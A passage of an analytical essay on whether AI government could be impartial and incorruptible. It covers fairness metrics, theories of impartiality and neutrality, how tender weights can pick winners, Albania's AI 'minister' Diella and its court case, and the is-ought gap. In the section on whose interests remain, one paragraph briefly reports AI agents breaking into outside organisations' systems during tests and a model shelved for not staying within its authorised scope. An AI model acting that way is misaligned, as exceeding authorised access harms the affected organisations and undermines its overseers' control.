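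Philosophers disagree about which statistical test a fair program must pass. Brian Hedden argues that, of the usual measures, fairness requires only calibration, because without it the same score would be stronger evidence against a member of one group than against a member of another. Lily Hu replies that an imperfect program that is calibrated for black and white defendants will not be calibrated for every other group those defendants belong to. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King look at the ratio of wrong flags to misses, as a sign of whether the court cares equally about each group. The invented program passes their test, with one wrong flag for every miss in both groups. COMPAS fails it because it made about three wrong flags for every two misses among black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants.

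*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties the choice to how the score is used. If a flag leads only to a second look, equal miss rates may matter most, but if it leads to detention, equal false-positive rates matter more. This seems sensible, but it is also a moral judgement about what detention does to people. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, thinks researchers get stuck because they judge one decision procedure in isolation. If a county offered high scorers help with housing and drug treatment instead of detaining them, for example, a false positive would do much less harm, though the county would need to be willing to fund that help. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and a machine that treats like cases alike must still be given a standard for which cases are alike.

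### Giving everyone's interests equal weight

In the hospital example, equal weight seems to mean setting *w*, the weight on a death in the valley, at 1. But a board that sets it at 1.2 can still be impartial if it would give the same extra weight to any remote place, whoever lived there, because it is then acting on a view about remoteness. It is partial if it chose 1.2 because the chairwoman's parents live in the valley.

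One way to enforce equal weight is to imagine people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used this idea, which Rawls named the veil of ignorance. Behind the veil, a rich man can't argue for low taxes on the rich, because he doesn't know he is rich. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what people would choose behind the veil.

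Suppose society has three groups of equal size. Policy X gives their members 9, 5 and 1 units of welfare respectively, and policy Y gives everyone 4.

Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of landing in each group. Policy X is then worth (9 + 5 + 1) / 3 = 5 to her on average, and policy Y is worth 4, so she picks X. Rawls denied his choosers any information about their own society, so they have no basis for giving each position a one-in-three chance. They can't leave if things turn out badly, either. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst position, which is worth 1 under X and 4 under Y, so they pick Y. (Rawls's actual theory concerns basic institutions, puts equal liberties first, and measures people's shares in goods such as income rather than in welfare. The example isolates his concern for the worst off.)

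Both methods are impartial in the sense that their verdicts don't depend on which group gets what. If the group with 9 swapped places with the group with 1, neither verdict would change. Many other rules pass the same test. A government could add the square roots of the three numbers, which gives some extra weight to the people who have least. The totals are then 6.2 for X and 6 for Y, so X wins. If the government multiplied the numbers instead, which favours the badly off more strongly, Y would win by 64 to 45.

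The choice between these rules matters. Harsanyi's average would still rank X above Y if X gave the first group 15 and the other two nothing. Rawls's rule would still rank Y above X if Y gave everyone 1.1, even though the first two groups would lose nearly everything they had. Most people will dislike at least one of these results, but their dislike comes from a view about how much inequality to accept, and impartiality alone does not determine that view.

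It is also debatable whether giving people equal weight means adding them up. John Taurek considered a lifeguard who can save either one drowning person or five others. Most people say she should obviously save the five. Taurek thought she should toss a coin, because that gives each of the six an equal chance of rescue. Always saving the larger group would leave the one person no chance. Few philosophers have followed him. But if he is right, the authority's calculation is mistaken whatever *w* anyone chooses, because it assumes that three deaths in the city are worse than two in the valley.

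Impartiality also requires deciding who counts. Sen calls Rawls's method "closed" impartiality, because the people behind the veil all belong to one society and choose for that society. Foreigners affected by its policies get no say, and its members can treat one another fairly while sharing a prejudice against outsiders. A system that weighed every citizen equally would still need instructions about immigrants, people not yet born, and animals.

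Sen's best-known example, from *The Idea of Justice* (2009), does not involve welfare totals. Three children are quarrelling over a flute. Anne says it should be hers because only she can play it. Bob says he is too poor to have any toys of his own, while the other two have plenty. Carla says she spent months making the flute and the others turned up just as she finished. None of them disputes the facts the others give.

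A utilitarian, who wants the most happiness, will probably favour Anne, while an egalitarian will favour Bob. A libertarian will say that Carla owns the flute because she made it. Each can state their principle without naming a child, and would apply it the same way if the children changed places. An AI arbiter that had never met the children would be perfectly disinterested, but that would not be enough for it to decide who should get the flute.

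### Taking no side between ways of life

Neutrality is a stronger demand. Rawls held that each person is entitled to their own view of what makes a life worth living, which he called a conception of the good, and that the law should neither impose nor suppress such views. By that standard, an AI government would have to rule Catholics, atheists and people who mainly value being left alone without siding with any of them.

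An AI that only advises could come fairly close to impartiality. It could set out the arguments for and against letting shops open on Sundays in terms that both sides would recognise. Researchers have measured a political slant in the answers of existing language models, however, so being a machine does not guarantee that a system is neutral. An AI that governs has to either let the shops open or keep them shut. Letting them open would not be neutral, because some objectors want a day on which the whole town rests together, and they cannot get that just by staying at home themselves.

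Thomas Nagel made a similar complaint about the veil of ignorance in 1973. Rawls hides people's conceptions of the good from them so that they can reach agreement. Nagel thought this already presupposed "a liberal, individualistic conception", on which the best thing to wish for anyone is the freedom to pursue their own path. Someone who cares most about a shared religious or communal life has to set that aside when choosing principles.

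Brian Barry defended neutrality with an argument from doubt. He said people may keep their religious and moral convictions, but nobody can be certain enough of them to justify imposing them on others by law. Critics answered that this doubt is itself a partisan position, since many believers are certain. Barry replied that the position only has to be one that nobody could reasonably reject. That may be a good answer, but a machine that used it would need a standard for deciding which citizens were being reasonable, and devout citizens would question who had set that standard.

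Neutrality can still be useful as a policy of restraint. For example, a state can decline to establish a church, which keeps much of the argument about religion out of politics. But when people disagree about the law itself, as with Sunday opening or abortion, any government that decides will take a side.

### Whether partiality is sometimes right

William Godwin defended an extreme form of impartiality. In 1793 he imagined a fire in which there is time to rescue either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands of people, or a chambermaid. Godwin said he would save the archbishop, and that he ought to do so even if the chambermaid were his own wife or mother, because her relationship to him would not change which choice was right.

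Bernard Williams thought that a man who sees his wife in danger and stops to work out whether morality permits him to save her has had "one thought too many". More broadly, he argued that people's deepest attachments and projects are part of who they are and give them reasons to go on living. If morality required them to treat these as one set of interests among millions, he thought, they would have no reason left to care about morality.

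If Williams is right, a completely impartial official may be a poor model of good judgement. The usual reply is that it depends on the role. A father may put his own daughter first at home, but not when he sits on a school admissions panel. Everybody may have reason to accept a rule that lets parents favour their own children, so favouritism in private life can have an impartial justification. Baron (1991), in *Impartiality and friendship*, argues that many attacks on impartiality fail because they confuse impartiality in choosing rules with impartiality in everyday decisions. Barry wrote that common sense confines strict impartiality to "judges and bureaucrats acting in their official capacities". AI government would replace people in those roles, and a machine has no family to favour, so Williams's challenge has much less force against it than against Godwin.

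An impartial official still governs people who have attachments. A system that counted only travel time would treat a long drive to a dying mother the same as an equally long drive to a warehouse. *Impartiality* (Cottingham, 1998) describes an Aristotelian tradition in which friendship and similar ties are part of developing as a human being. Anyone who accepts that view will want the government to protect people's freedom to be partial, and will have to include this among the government's goals.

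Governments are also partial, and voters expect them to be. A rich country's health ministry spends nearly all its money on its own residents, although the same money would often save more lives in a poor country. An AI that gave every person equal weight would start moving the budget abroad. Supporters of AI government almost never have this in mind. They want a system that is impartial between citizens but favours them over everyone else, and they would have to instruct it to do that.

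Impartiality limits the reasons a board can use when it decides whether to close a valley's hospital. The board can't keep the hospital open because the chairwoman's parents live nearby, or close it because the valley votes for the opposition. If it closes this hospital, it has to be willing to close any other in the same position. Meeting these conditions would be an improvement, and in some countries a very large one. But two boards that meet them all can still disagree about closing the hospital if they weigh a death in the valley differently.

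## Whether removing the official removes corruption and party interest

Supporters of AI government would say that the surest way to stop a chairwoman from favouring her parents' valley is to replace her with a program. They want to prevent both corruption and party interest from influencing decisions. Corruption is the abuse of public power for private gain, as when an official sells a road contract or gives it to his brother-in-law. Party interest can distort the same decision even when nobody takes money. A minister who has a road built through a marginal constituency may break no law, but he is spending public funds to keep his party in office.

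A program seems immune to corruption and party interest because it doesn't want money, has no relatives and will never stand for re-election. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has argued that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*. He calls Albania a nation of cousins. In a country where people are so closely connected, even an honest official will often have to judge a bid from a friend.

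The point about reprisals may be the strongest part of the argument. Some officials favour a firm out of fear rather than greed, and a criminal group can't intimidate a program. A program can also apply the same criteria to every bid and record each step, which a bribed official tries to avoid. If corruption requires someone to bribe or frighten, removing that person should end it.

But a public purchase passes through many hands, and the program would replace only some of them.

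### Where people still decide in a tender

In a public tender, firms compete for a government contract. Suppose the health authority has closed the valley hospital and wants a firm to build the new stroke unit in the city. The authority lets a program compare the bids.

| Stage | What a program could do | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Forecast the number of stroke patients | Whether to build, how large, and in which city |
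| Criteria | Check which firms meet them | What a firm must have done or own before it may bid |
| Weights | Apply them to every bid | How much extra to pay for a better building |
| Data | Compare documents with tax and company registers | What inspectors write about a firm's earlier work |
| Scoring | Rank the prices, perhaps grade the proposals | What counts as a good proposal |
| Award | Name the highest scorer | Whether to sign, or cancel and start again |
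| Appeal | Produce a record of the scoring | Whether a losing firm's complaint is justified |

A corrupt official can steer the contract at the second stage. Suppose he requires every bidder to have built two stroke units in the region in the past five years, and only one firm has. The program will find one eligible bid and correctly declare it the winner. The requirement also looks prudent, because building a hospital takes experience.

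The program also depends on the information people give it. It can check that a firm has paid its taxes, but not whether the inspector who praised the firm's last building ever visited the site. And a firm can afford to bid low if it expects to agree expensive changes to the plans, after it wins, with the official who supervises the work.

Firms can also cheat with no official involved. Three builders might agree that one will win a contract and the other two will bid too high on purpose. Software could help detect such agreements, because they can leave patterns across many tenders that no single official would notice.

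### How the weights can decide the winner

Two firms bid for the stroke unit. Firm A is cheaper and firm B offers a better building. Each gets a score out of 100 for price and another for quality.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price score | 90 | 70 |
| Quality score | 60 | 85 |
| Total if price counts 60% and quality 40% | 78 | 76 |
| Total if they count equally | 75 | 77.5 |

With the first set of weights A wins, and with the second B wins. If *p* is the share of the total that depends on price, the two totals are

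A = 90*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 + 30*p*

B = 70*p* + 85(1 − *p*) = 85 − 15*p*

A and B tie when *p* is 5/9, or about 56%. A wins above that, and B wins below it. Whoever sets the weights can therefore choose the winner, even though the program does the arithmetic correctly.

This power has limits. If A were better on both price and quality, no weights could make B win. An official who has to publish the weights before the bids arrive must also guess what the firms will offer, although one who has bought buildings in the same city for ten years can probably guess quite well.

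It would be hard to prove he had done anything wrong, because neither set of weights mentions a firm and a reasonable person could defend either. An official who honestly thinks patients deserve a better building can choose the same weights as one whose cousin owns firm B.

The method of turning prices into scores matters too. A common formula gives the cheapest bid 100 points and every other bid 100 × (lowest price / its own price). Suppose A bids €10 million, B bids about €12.9 million, and a third firm, C, bids €9 million for a building of very poor quality. The formula gives A and B the price scores in the table. If price counts for 55%, B beats A by 76.75 to 76.5, and C is far behind. If C then withdraws, A becomes the cheapest bidder and its price score rises to 100, while B's rises only to about 78, so A wins by 82 to 81. Somebody who persuaded or frightened C into leaving could therefore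 change the winner without changing A's bid, B's bid or the weights.

A law can set the weights instead of leaving them to individual officials. Ukraine, for instance, has required price to carry at least 70% of the score in most tenders. Under that rule, A would win the contract. This leaves less room for favouritism, but parliament has then settled the value premise for every purchaser by giving price most of the weight, even for a purchaser with good reasons to pay more for a hospital. An AI system could instead set the weights for each tender, but it would then be deciding how many euros a better stroke unit is worth, and its developers or the government could influence that decision.

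### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Albania has made the most prominent attempt to use AI against corruption in tenders. Tirana Times describes procurement as one of the country's most scandal-prone sectors, where contracts worth billions of euros for roads, hospitals and energy projects have long drawn allegations of kickbacks and favouritism. The European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030, wants it to do more about corruption.

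Diella, whose name means "sun", started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which answers directly to the prime minister, developed it with Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*. Diella was later given an animated face and traditional Albanian dress.

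In September 2025 Rama presented Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. He promised in a speech quoted by DW that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Charter 97 (2026) reported that the avatar, in a speech to parliament, claimed to have "no personal ambitions or interests".

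Rama also said that he was handing over only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. He can't fully keep both promises, because if a person still makes the final decision, someone can still try to bribe that person.

Most of Diella's known work is clerical. A pensioner, for example, can request a certificate aloud, specify whether it is for use in Albania or abroad, and receive it. By September 2025, Diella had handled about 972,000 interactions and digitally sealed about 36,000 documents, according to government figures reported by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *阿爾巴尼亞AI助理升級 民眾語音申辦服務更輕鬆*. This may save time for people who used to queue, but it doesn't show how Diella would judge a tender.

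The evidence on tenders is thin and partly contradictory. Charter 97 mentions a December 2025 analysis by experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations, who credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. But the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. The favourable analysis is also hard to reconcile with IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which in August 2026 still described monitoring purchases and evaluating tenders as things Diella would eventually do.

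#### The investigation into the agency

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors acted against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). Both women were soon under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money.

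These are allegations. Prosecutors had charged the director and her deputy by August 2026 but had not indicted anyone, IntelliNews reported, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. In mid-November the former director was still reporting to the prosecutors' office. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case does not show that anyone built the system corruptly.

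The AKSHI case shows where corruption could continue if a program scored the bids. Prosecutors suspect the two officials of favouring companies through unlawful criteria, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. The alleged kidnapping concerned appeals. If both allegations are true, the wrongdoing took place before and after the scoring, and a program that scored every bid perfectly would not have prevented it. In the Digi24 article, Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, argues more broadly that if the institutions running the system lack integrity, AI may become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse.

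The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, brought a separate case in February 2026. She told reporters that her contract covered only the assistant on the services portal, and she asked a court to suspend the virtual minister, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government rejected her claims.

#### What the Constitutional Court decided

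Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party challenged the two decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister powers with no basis in the constitution or law. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the Constitutional Court rejected their request, leaving the decrees in force, as reported in Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

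The court published its reasons on 9 November. Much of the reasoning was procedural. The court can review general rules in the abstract, but it held that these provisions set no general rule because they were addressed only to the prime minister. It also held that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over the powers of state bodies, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

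The court found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the Council of Ministers. Radio Nacional (2026) reports that the judges described it as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, which helps people process procurement data faster. Using such a tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace an official's powers, and the official remains responsible for whatever he does with it. The court also wanted any public use of AI to have a clear legal basis and human oversight, and institutions to be able to suspend a system if someone might be manipulating its data.

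One judge agreed with the result but thought that the majority had gone beyond what the applicants had asked. Two others, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to the summary in 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they thought the court should have decided the substance of the case. They argued that an AI system cannot be a minister, because a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also argued that calling Diella a minister was more than a matter of image, because it conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised.

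The majority and the dissenters were closer than the result suggests. The dissenters thought that software could not be a minister, and the majority upheld the decrees partly because it found that Diella wasn't one. Legally, then, Diella is an AI adviser, and Albania has not tried AI technocracy.

The ruling also points to a problem with the original promise. Someone has to be responsible for each award, and it would be unfair to hold an official responsible for decisions she couldn't refuse. But if she can refuse them, a firm has a reason to bribe her. Albania can make bribery harder by requiring her to publish her reasons whenever she overrules the system, but it can't eliminate the risk without taking away the power that makes it fair to hold her responsible.

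#### A second system

On 17 November 2026, Rama announced that a second AI system, Gjoni, would soon join Diella (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). The announcement accompanied a new centralised model for public purchasing. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid.

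Rama was more cautious this time. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen and that anyone with concerns would be able to check it by hand. He expects losing firms to want to look at every page at first. These checks would help a lot if the firms can also see who set the criteria and weights, and when.

### Where software has reduced corruption

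The better evidence comes from countries that used software less ambitiously, to let more firms and citizens see what officials were doing or to identify where auditors should look.

Ukraine made its ProZorro system compulsory for public bodies in 2016. In the standard auction, firms lower their prices over three rounds without seeing one another's names. The system then publishes the bids and documents, and a companion website lets citizens and campaigners report suspicious tenders. *Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine* (Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder, 2019) compared competitive tenders from before and after the reform and found some evidence of more bidders, lower costs and quicker contracting. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure bribery. Much else was changing in Ukraine at the time, so it is hard to say how much ProZorro contributed.

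India and Indonesia allow a cleaner comparison, because different regions adopted electronic procurement at different times. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) used those differences to study public works. Software did not choose the winning firms in either country. The study found no evidence that governments paid less, but roads in India were better, projects in Indonesia had fewer delays, and winning firms more often came from outside the region. The last finding suggests that contracts had become harder to keep among local friends, or at least easier for outsiders to hear about.

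The best evidence on audits comes from Brazil, where for years the federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited their spending of federal money. Because the choice was random, researchers could compare places that had already been audited with places that had not. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. The paper attributed most of the effect to officials' fear of legal and other penalties rather than of losing elections.

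Software could help such audits find more corruption. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a program on Brazilian municipal budgets and past audit results, then tested it on municipalities left out of the training data. In their simulation, auditors who used its predictions to choose municipalities would have found almost twice as many corrupt ones as they did by lottery, with the same number of audits.

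A rough calculation shows why that would matter. A bribe is worth taking, for someone who thinks only of money, if

bribe > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

Suppose the bribe is €50,000 and getting caught would cost the official €1 million in lost salary, fines and legal fees. If his chance of getting caught is 4%, the expected cost is €40,000, which is less than the bribe. If better targeting doubles the chance to 8%, the expected cost rises to €80,000, which is more than the bribe. The official is as greedy as before, but he has less reason to take the bribe.

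But the simulation used past budgets, written by people who did not know a program would read them. Officials who learned which spending patterns attract auditors would try to avoid those patterns. They could not avoid random selection that way, so a sensible government might keep some random audits alongside the targeted ones. Brazil's federal auditors also use a program called Alice, which scans new tender notices and flags suspicious ones. People then investigate and have to decide whether a flagged tender is corrupt.

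Ending corruption entirely might save less money than supporters of AI government expect. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) compared what Italian public bodies paid for standard goods such as paper and computers. They estimated that at least 82% of the waste was passive, meaning that the officials who overpaid gained nothing from it. These officials might have been careless or had too many rules to follow. This partly supports the case for AI, because a program that knows what every other office paid could prevent many honest mistakes. But the benefit would come from better information, which officials could use while still making the decisions themselves.

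### Whose interests remain

The claim that a program has no interests of its own also needs qualifying. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. None of these systems stood to gain money or political office, but that did not guarantee that they would keep to the tasks people had given them.

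Whether an AI system serves a party's interest depends more on its owner's motives than on the program. Rama has joked that Diella is his daughter and "very loyal to her father". A procurement system that followed a prime minister's instructions could serve his party well without taking any money. He might tell it to favour road projects that can be finished within a year, which sounds like good management, and arrange for the roads to open just before an election. The system would still treat every bidder equally, so the opposition would find nothing to object to in the scores.

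Centralising procurement could also give a corrupt person more influence. A criminal group that bribes one of a thousand officials gets only the few contracts that official awards, but if one system helps award every contract, whoever can alter its criteria could influence every purchase in the country. But journalists and rival parties can watch one system more closely than a thousand offices, if the government publishes the system's rules and every change to them. IntelliNews noted in August 2026 that the Albanian government had promised auditable decisions but had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

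## Whether logic can yield values

Publishing a system's rules would show people which value premises it uses, but not whether those premises are right. Some supporters of AI government hope that a good enough reasoner could work out the right ones, much as a computer can prove theorems. According to the objection's first claim, this is impossible because values do not follow from facts by logic.

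In logic, a conclusion follows from its premises if there is no possible situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Such an argument is called valid.

### Hume's two claims

The claim goes back to Book III of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume complained that writers on morality start with statements about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not" in every sentence. He thought that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should explain how they had deduced it from statements of an entirely different kind, a deduction that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable".

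Policy papers often make the same jump:

1. Closing the valley hospital would cause two more deaths a year in the valley.
2. The money saved would pay for a stroke unit that prevents three deaths a year in the city.
3. Therefore the authority ought to close the hospital.

This argument is invalid. The flaw is easy to miss because many readers will assume, without noticing, that the authority ought to do whatever leads to the fewest deaths. Someone who thinks a health service must never withdraw emergency care from people who rely on it can accept 1 and 2 and reject 3 without contradicting herself. Adding more premises about costs and journey times would not change this.

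A single word can also hide the missing premise, as in "The hospital is inefficient, so it should close." If "inefficient" only means that each patient costs a lot to treat, nothing follows about whether the hospital should close. If it means that the hospital costs more than it is worth, the word already includes a judgment about the hospital's value.

Hume also argued, in an earlier section of the *Treatise* called *Of the influencing motives of the will*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out what he owes because he wants to pay it. If he did not care about the debt, he would not care about the sum either. This is why Hume called reason "the slave of the passions". He thought a desire can be unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses means that won't work. He concluded that someone who would rather see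 the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger is making no mistake of reasoning.

Hume's claim that reason alone cannot motivate us is independent of his claim that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is". Somebody might prove from the facts that she ought to give more to charity and still not care, so a valid derivation would not refute Hume on motivation. Only the is–ought gap bears on whether a machine could find values by logic. A program can act without passions, because it does whatever its objective or training favours. But the objective then sets the program's ends, as Hume thought the passions set ours, and arithmetic can't supply that objective.

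Hume also suggests why people believe in decisions made by pure logic. Some desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. A minister who thinks she closed the hospital because logic required it may have acted on a calm wish to save as many lives as possible, which is admirable but still a value premise.

### Prior's dilemma

The logician Arthur Prior showed in *The autonomy of ethics* (1960) that the claim that there is a gap between "is" and "ought" is false if stated carelessly. In a 2025 review of *Barriers to Entailment*, Charles Pigden presents Prior's argument as a dilemma built from two inferences.

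**Adding.** Tea-drinking is common in England. Therefore, either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

An argument can remove one of two alternatives and conclude the other. For example: tea-drinking is not common in England; either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot; therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both are valid. A sentence of the form "A or B" is true whenever A is true, and if it is true while A is false, B must be true. If every sentence is either factual or moral, then a moral conclusion follows from facts whichever kind the either-or sentence is. If it is moral, Adding takes us from a fact about tea to a moral conclusion. If it is factual, Removing takes us from two factual premises to the conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

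Nobody could use this to find out what to do, because the only factual reason to believe the either-or sentence is that tea-drinking *is* common in England, which contradicts the other premise of Removing. But a claim about what logic can never do must hold even for silly examples, so defenders of the gap had to state theirs better.

Pigden had defended a modified version in *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989). He noticed that the inference in Adding is just as valid if "are hedgehogs" replaces "ought to be shot", so its validity doesn't depend on the moral words. On his account, logic in general can't yield substantial conclusions about anything the premises don't mention, whether hedgehogs or obligations. This works only if "ought" is an ordinary word rather than a logical one like "all" or "or", so he has to deny that deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is really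 logic.

### Russell's repair

The philosopher Gillian Russell avoids that drawback. Her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) treats the is–ought gap as one of several similar barriers, and her paper *How to Prove Hume's Law* contains a short proof.

She starts from a standard picture in deontic logic, in which some of the ways the world could be count as ideal. "It ought to be that *p*", written O*p*, is true if *p* holds in every ideal world. "It is permissible that *p*" is true if *p* holds in at least one ideal world.

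Suppose there are only two possible worlds, one where the valley hospital stays open and one where it closes. In both, the next emergency department is 45 minutes away. If only the first world is ideal, "the hospital ought to stay open" is true. If instead only the second is ideal and nothing else changes, that sentence becomes false, while "the next emergency department is 45 minutes away" remains true. Russell defines a sentence as normative if a change in which worlds are ideal can, by itself, turn it from true to false, and as descriptive otherwise.

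The proof starts with a set of true descriptive premises and a normative conclusion. Changing which worlds are ideal can make the conclusion false, but the premises stay true because no such change can affect them. The premises can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

Sometimes, though, the premises rule out every change that would make the conclusion false, so Russell adds an exception. Her theorem is that a normative conclusion never follows from descriptive premises unless, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion is true no matter which worlds are ideal.

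Adding falls under the exception. If tea-drinking is common in England, the either-or sentence is true whatever ought to happen to New Zealanders. Removing is not a counterexample either, because its premises, taken together, are not purely descriptive. If tea-drinking is uncommon, the truth of the either-or sentence depends entirely on what ought to happen to New Zealanders, so the premises already contain moral content.

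The exception also covers a more useful case, which George Mavrodes raised in 1964. Many philosophers believe that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, the fact that no surgeon can be in the valley and the city at the same moment implies that no surgeon ought to be. This conclusion is normative, and it holds whichever worlds are ideal, because no possible world has a surgeon in two places at once. Facts can therefore cancel a supposed duty by showing that nobody could carry it out. But the health authority can either close its hospital or keep it open, so it can't work out which to do from facts alone.

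### Searle's promise

John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to cross the gap with an everyday example.

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith.
3. So Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

To get from 1 to 2, Searle added a fact about English, that people make promises by saying these words, and some ordinary facts about the occasion, such as that Jones was serious and sober and wasn't acting in a play. Step 3 follows from 2 by definition, because promising is taking on an obligation.

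The last two steps require other things to be equal, since Smith might have released Jones from the promise, or something more important might have come up. Searle denied that this condition introduces a value. If nobody can give a reason against paying, the condition is met without anyone evaluating anything. If a critic still objects, Searle would move the condition into the conclusion, since "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought" statement.

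One objection is that Searle has assumed, without saying so, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle answered that this principle is true by definition, like the statement that triangles have three sides. Anyone who calls something a promise already grants that, other things being equal, the speaker ought to keep it. Whether a society should have the practice of promising at all is a separate question, asked from outside the practice.

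Antony Flew, in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), located the weak point in the word "promised", since people can use such words in a detached or a committed way. A historian can report that a community classed a man as an infidel, and that he met all its factual criteria, without agreeing that anybody should shun him. An anthropologist can likewise report that Jones did what these people call promising, but it follows only that Jones ought to pay *by their rules*. To conclude that he really ought to pay, the speaker must use "promised" as a participant who accepts the practice, and that acceptance is the value premise.

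Searle had foreseen something like this. He said that a parallel argument about other people's rules does not undermine his own argument, which he meant literally. Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, also argue that his reply to critics of naturalism was not the disaster people sometimes think it was. They stress his distinction between brute facts, such as Jones making certain sounds, and institutional facts, such as Jones having promised, which exist only because of rules.

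Flew still seems to have the stronger argument. In a slave-owning society, one could argue in the same way from a signed bill of sale that a runaway ought to return to his owner. Someone who rejects that conclusion is refusing to take part in the institution, not misunderstanding the word "owner", and it would be strange if her refusal were a logical error.

However, much of government does consist of institutional facts. If a statute requires emergency care within 30 minutes of every resident, a program can work out what officials legally ought to do without anyone first solving the problems of moral philosophy. Searle's derivation describes that kind of administration fairly well, but it doesn't help a parliament decide whether to repeal the statute.

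### Moore's open question

One could try to avoid Hume's objection by defining "good" in factual terms. If "good" *meant* "raises average life satisfaction", a survey could establish that a policy was good.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued against defining "good" as a natural property such as life satisfaction. Someone can understand every word of the question "This policy raises life satisfaction, but is it good?" and still sensibly ask it, whereas someone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried has not understood the word "bachelor". Moore thought the question stays open whichever natural property replaces life satisfaction, and concluded that "good" does not mean the same as any of them.

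This is a point about what moral words mean, whereas Hume's passage is about which conclusions follow from which premises. *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* separates these two claims and adds a third, that moral properties are a special kind of thing beyond the natural world. One can accept the logical gap without accepting the other two claims. There is a similar gap for hedgehogs, since premises that don't mention them can't entail a substantive conclusion about them, but no one infers from this that hedgehogs are supernatural.

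Moore's argument is also less secure than Hume's. In 1700, a person who understood the word "water" could sensibly have asked whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, if somebody had explained the elements to her. Her question would have shown only that the words differ in meaning, since water is in fact made of hydrogen and oxygen. Goodness could similarly turn out to be some natural property, even if the definition of "good" doesn't mention it. But a developer who writes "public good = reported life satisfaction" into a program has chosen a value premise rather than discovered what goodness is, and citizens can still ask whether that premise is right.

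### Values from reason alone

Immanuel Kant held that practical reason, which is reasoning about what to do, yields a moral law by itself. Such a law has to bind every rational being, whatever that being wants, so it can't rest on anyone's desires. Kant thought that if one sets all desires aside, only the form of a law is left, namely that it holds for everybody. From this he derived the categorical imperative, which in its first version requires people to act only on a maxim that they could also will as a universal law.

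Elijah Millgram describes how recent Kantians have turned Kant's test into a procedure that starts by identifying the maxim, which is the principle behind an action, including the action's purpose. In Kant's best-known example, a man who needs money considers borrowing it by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises and his own would get him nothing, so he can't will both his lie and a world where everybody tells it.

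Alan Gewirth made a more explicit attempt in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argued from what anyone who acts must accept, on pain of contradicting herself:

1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I can't achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
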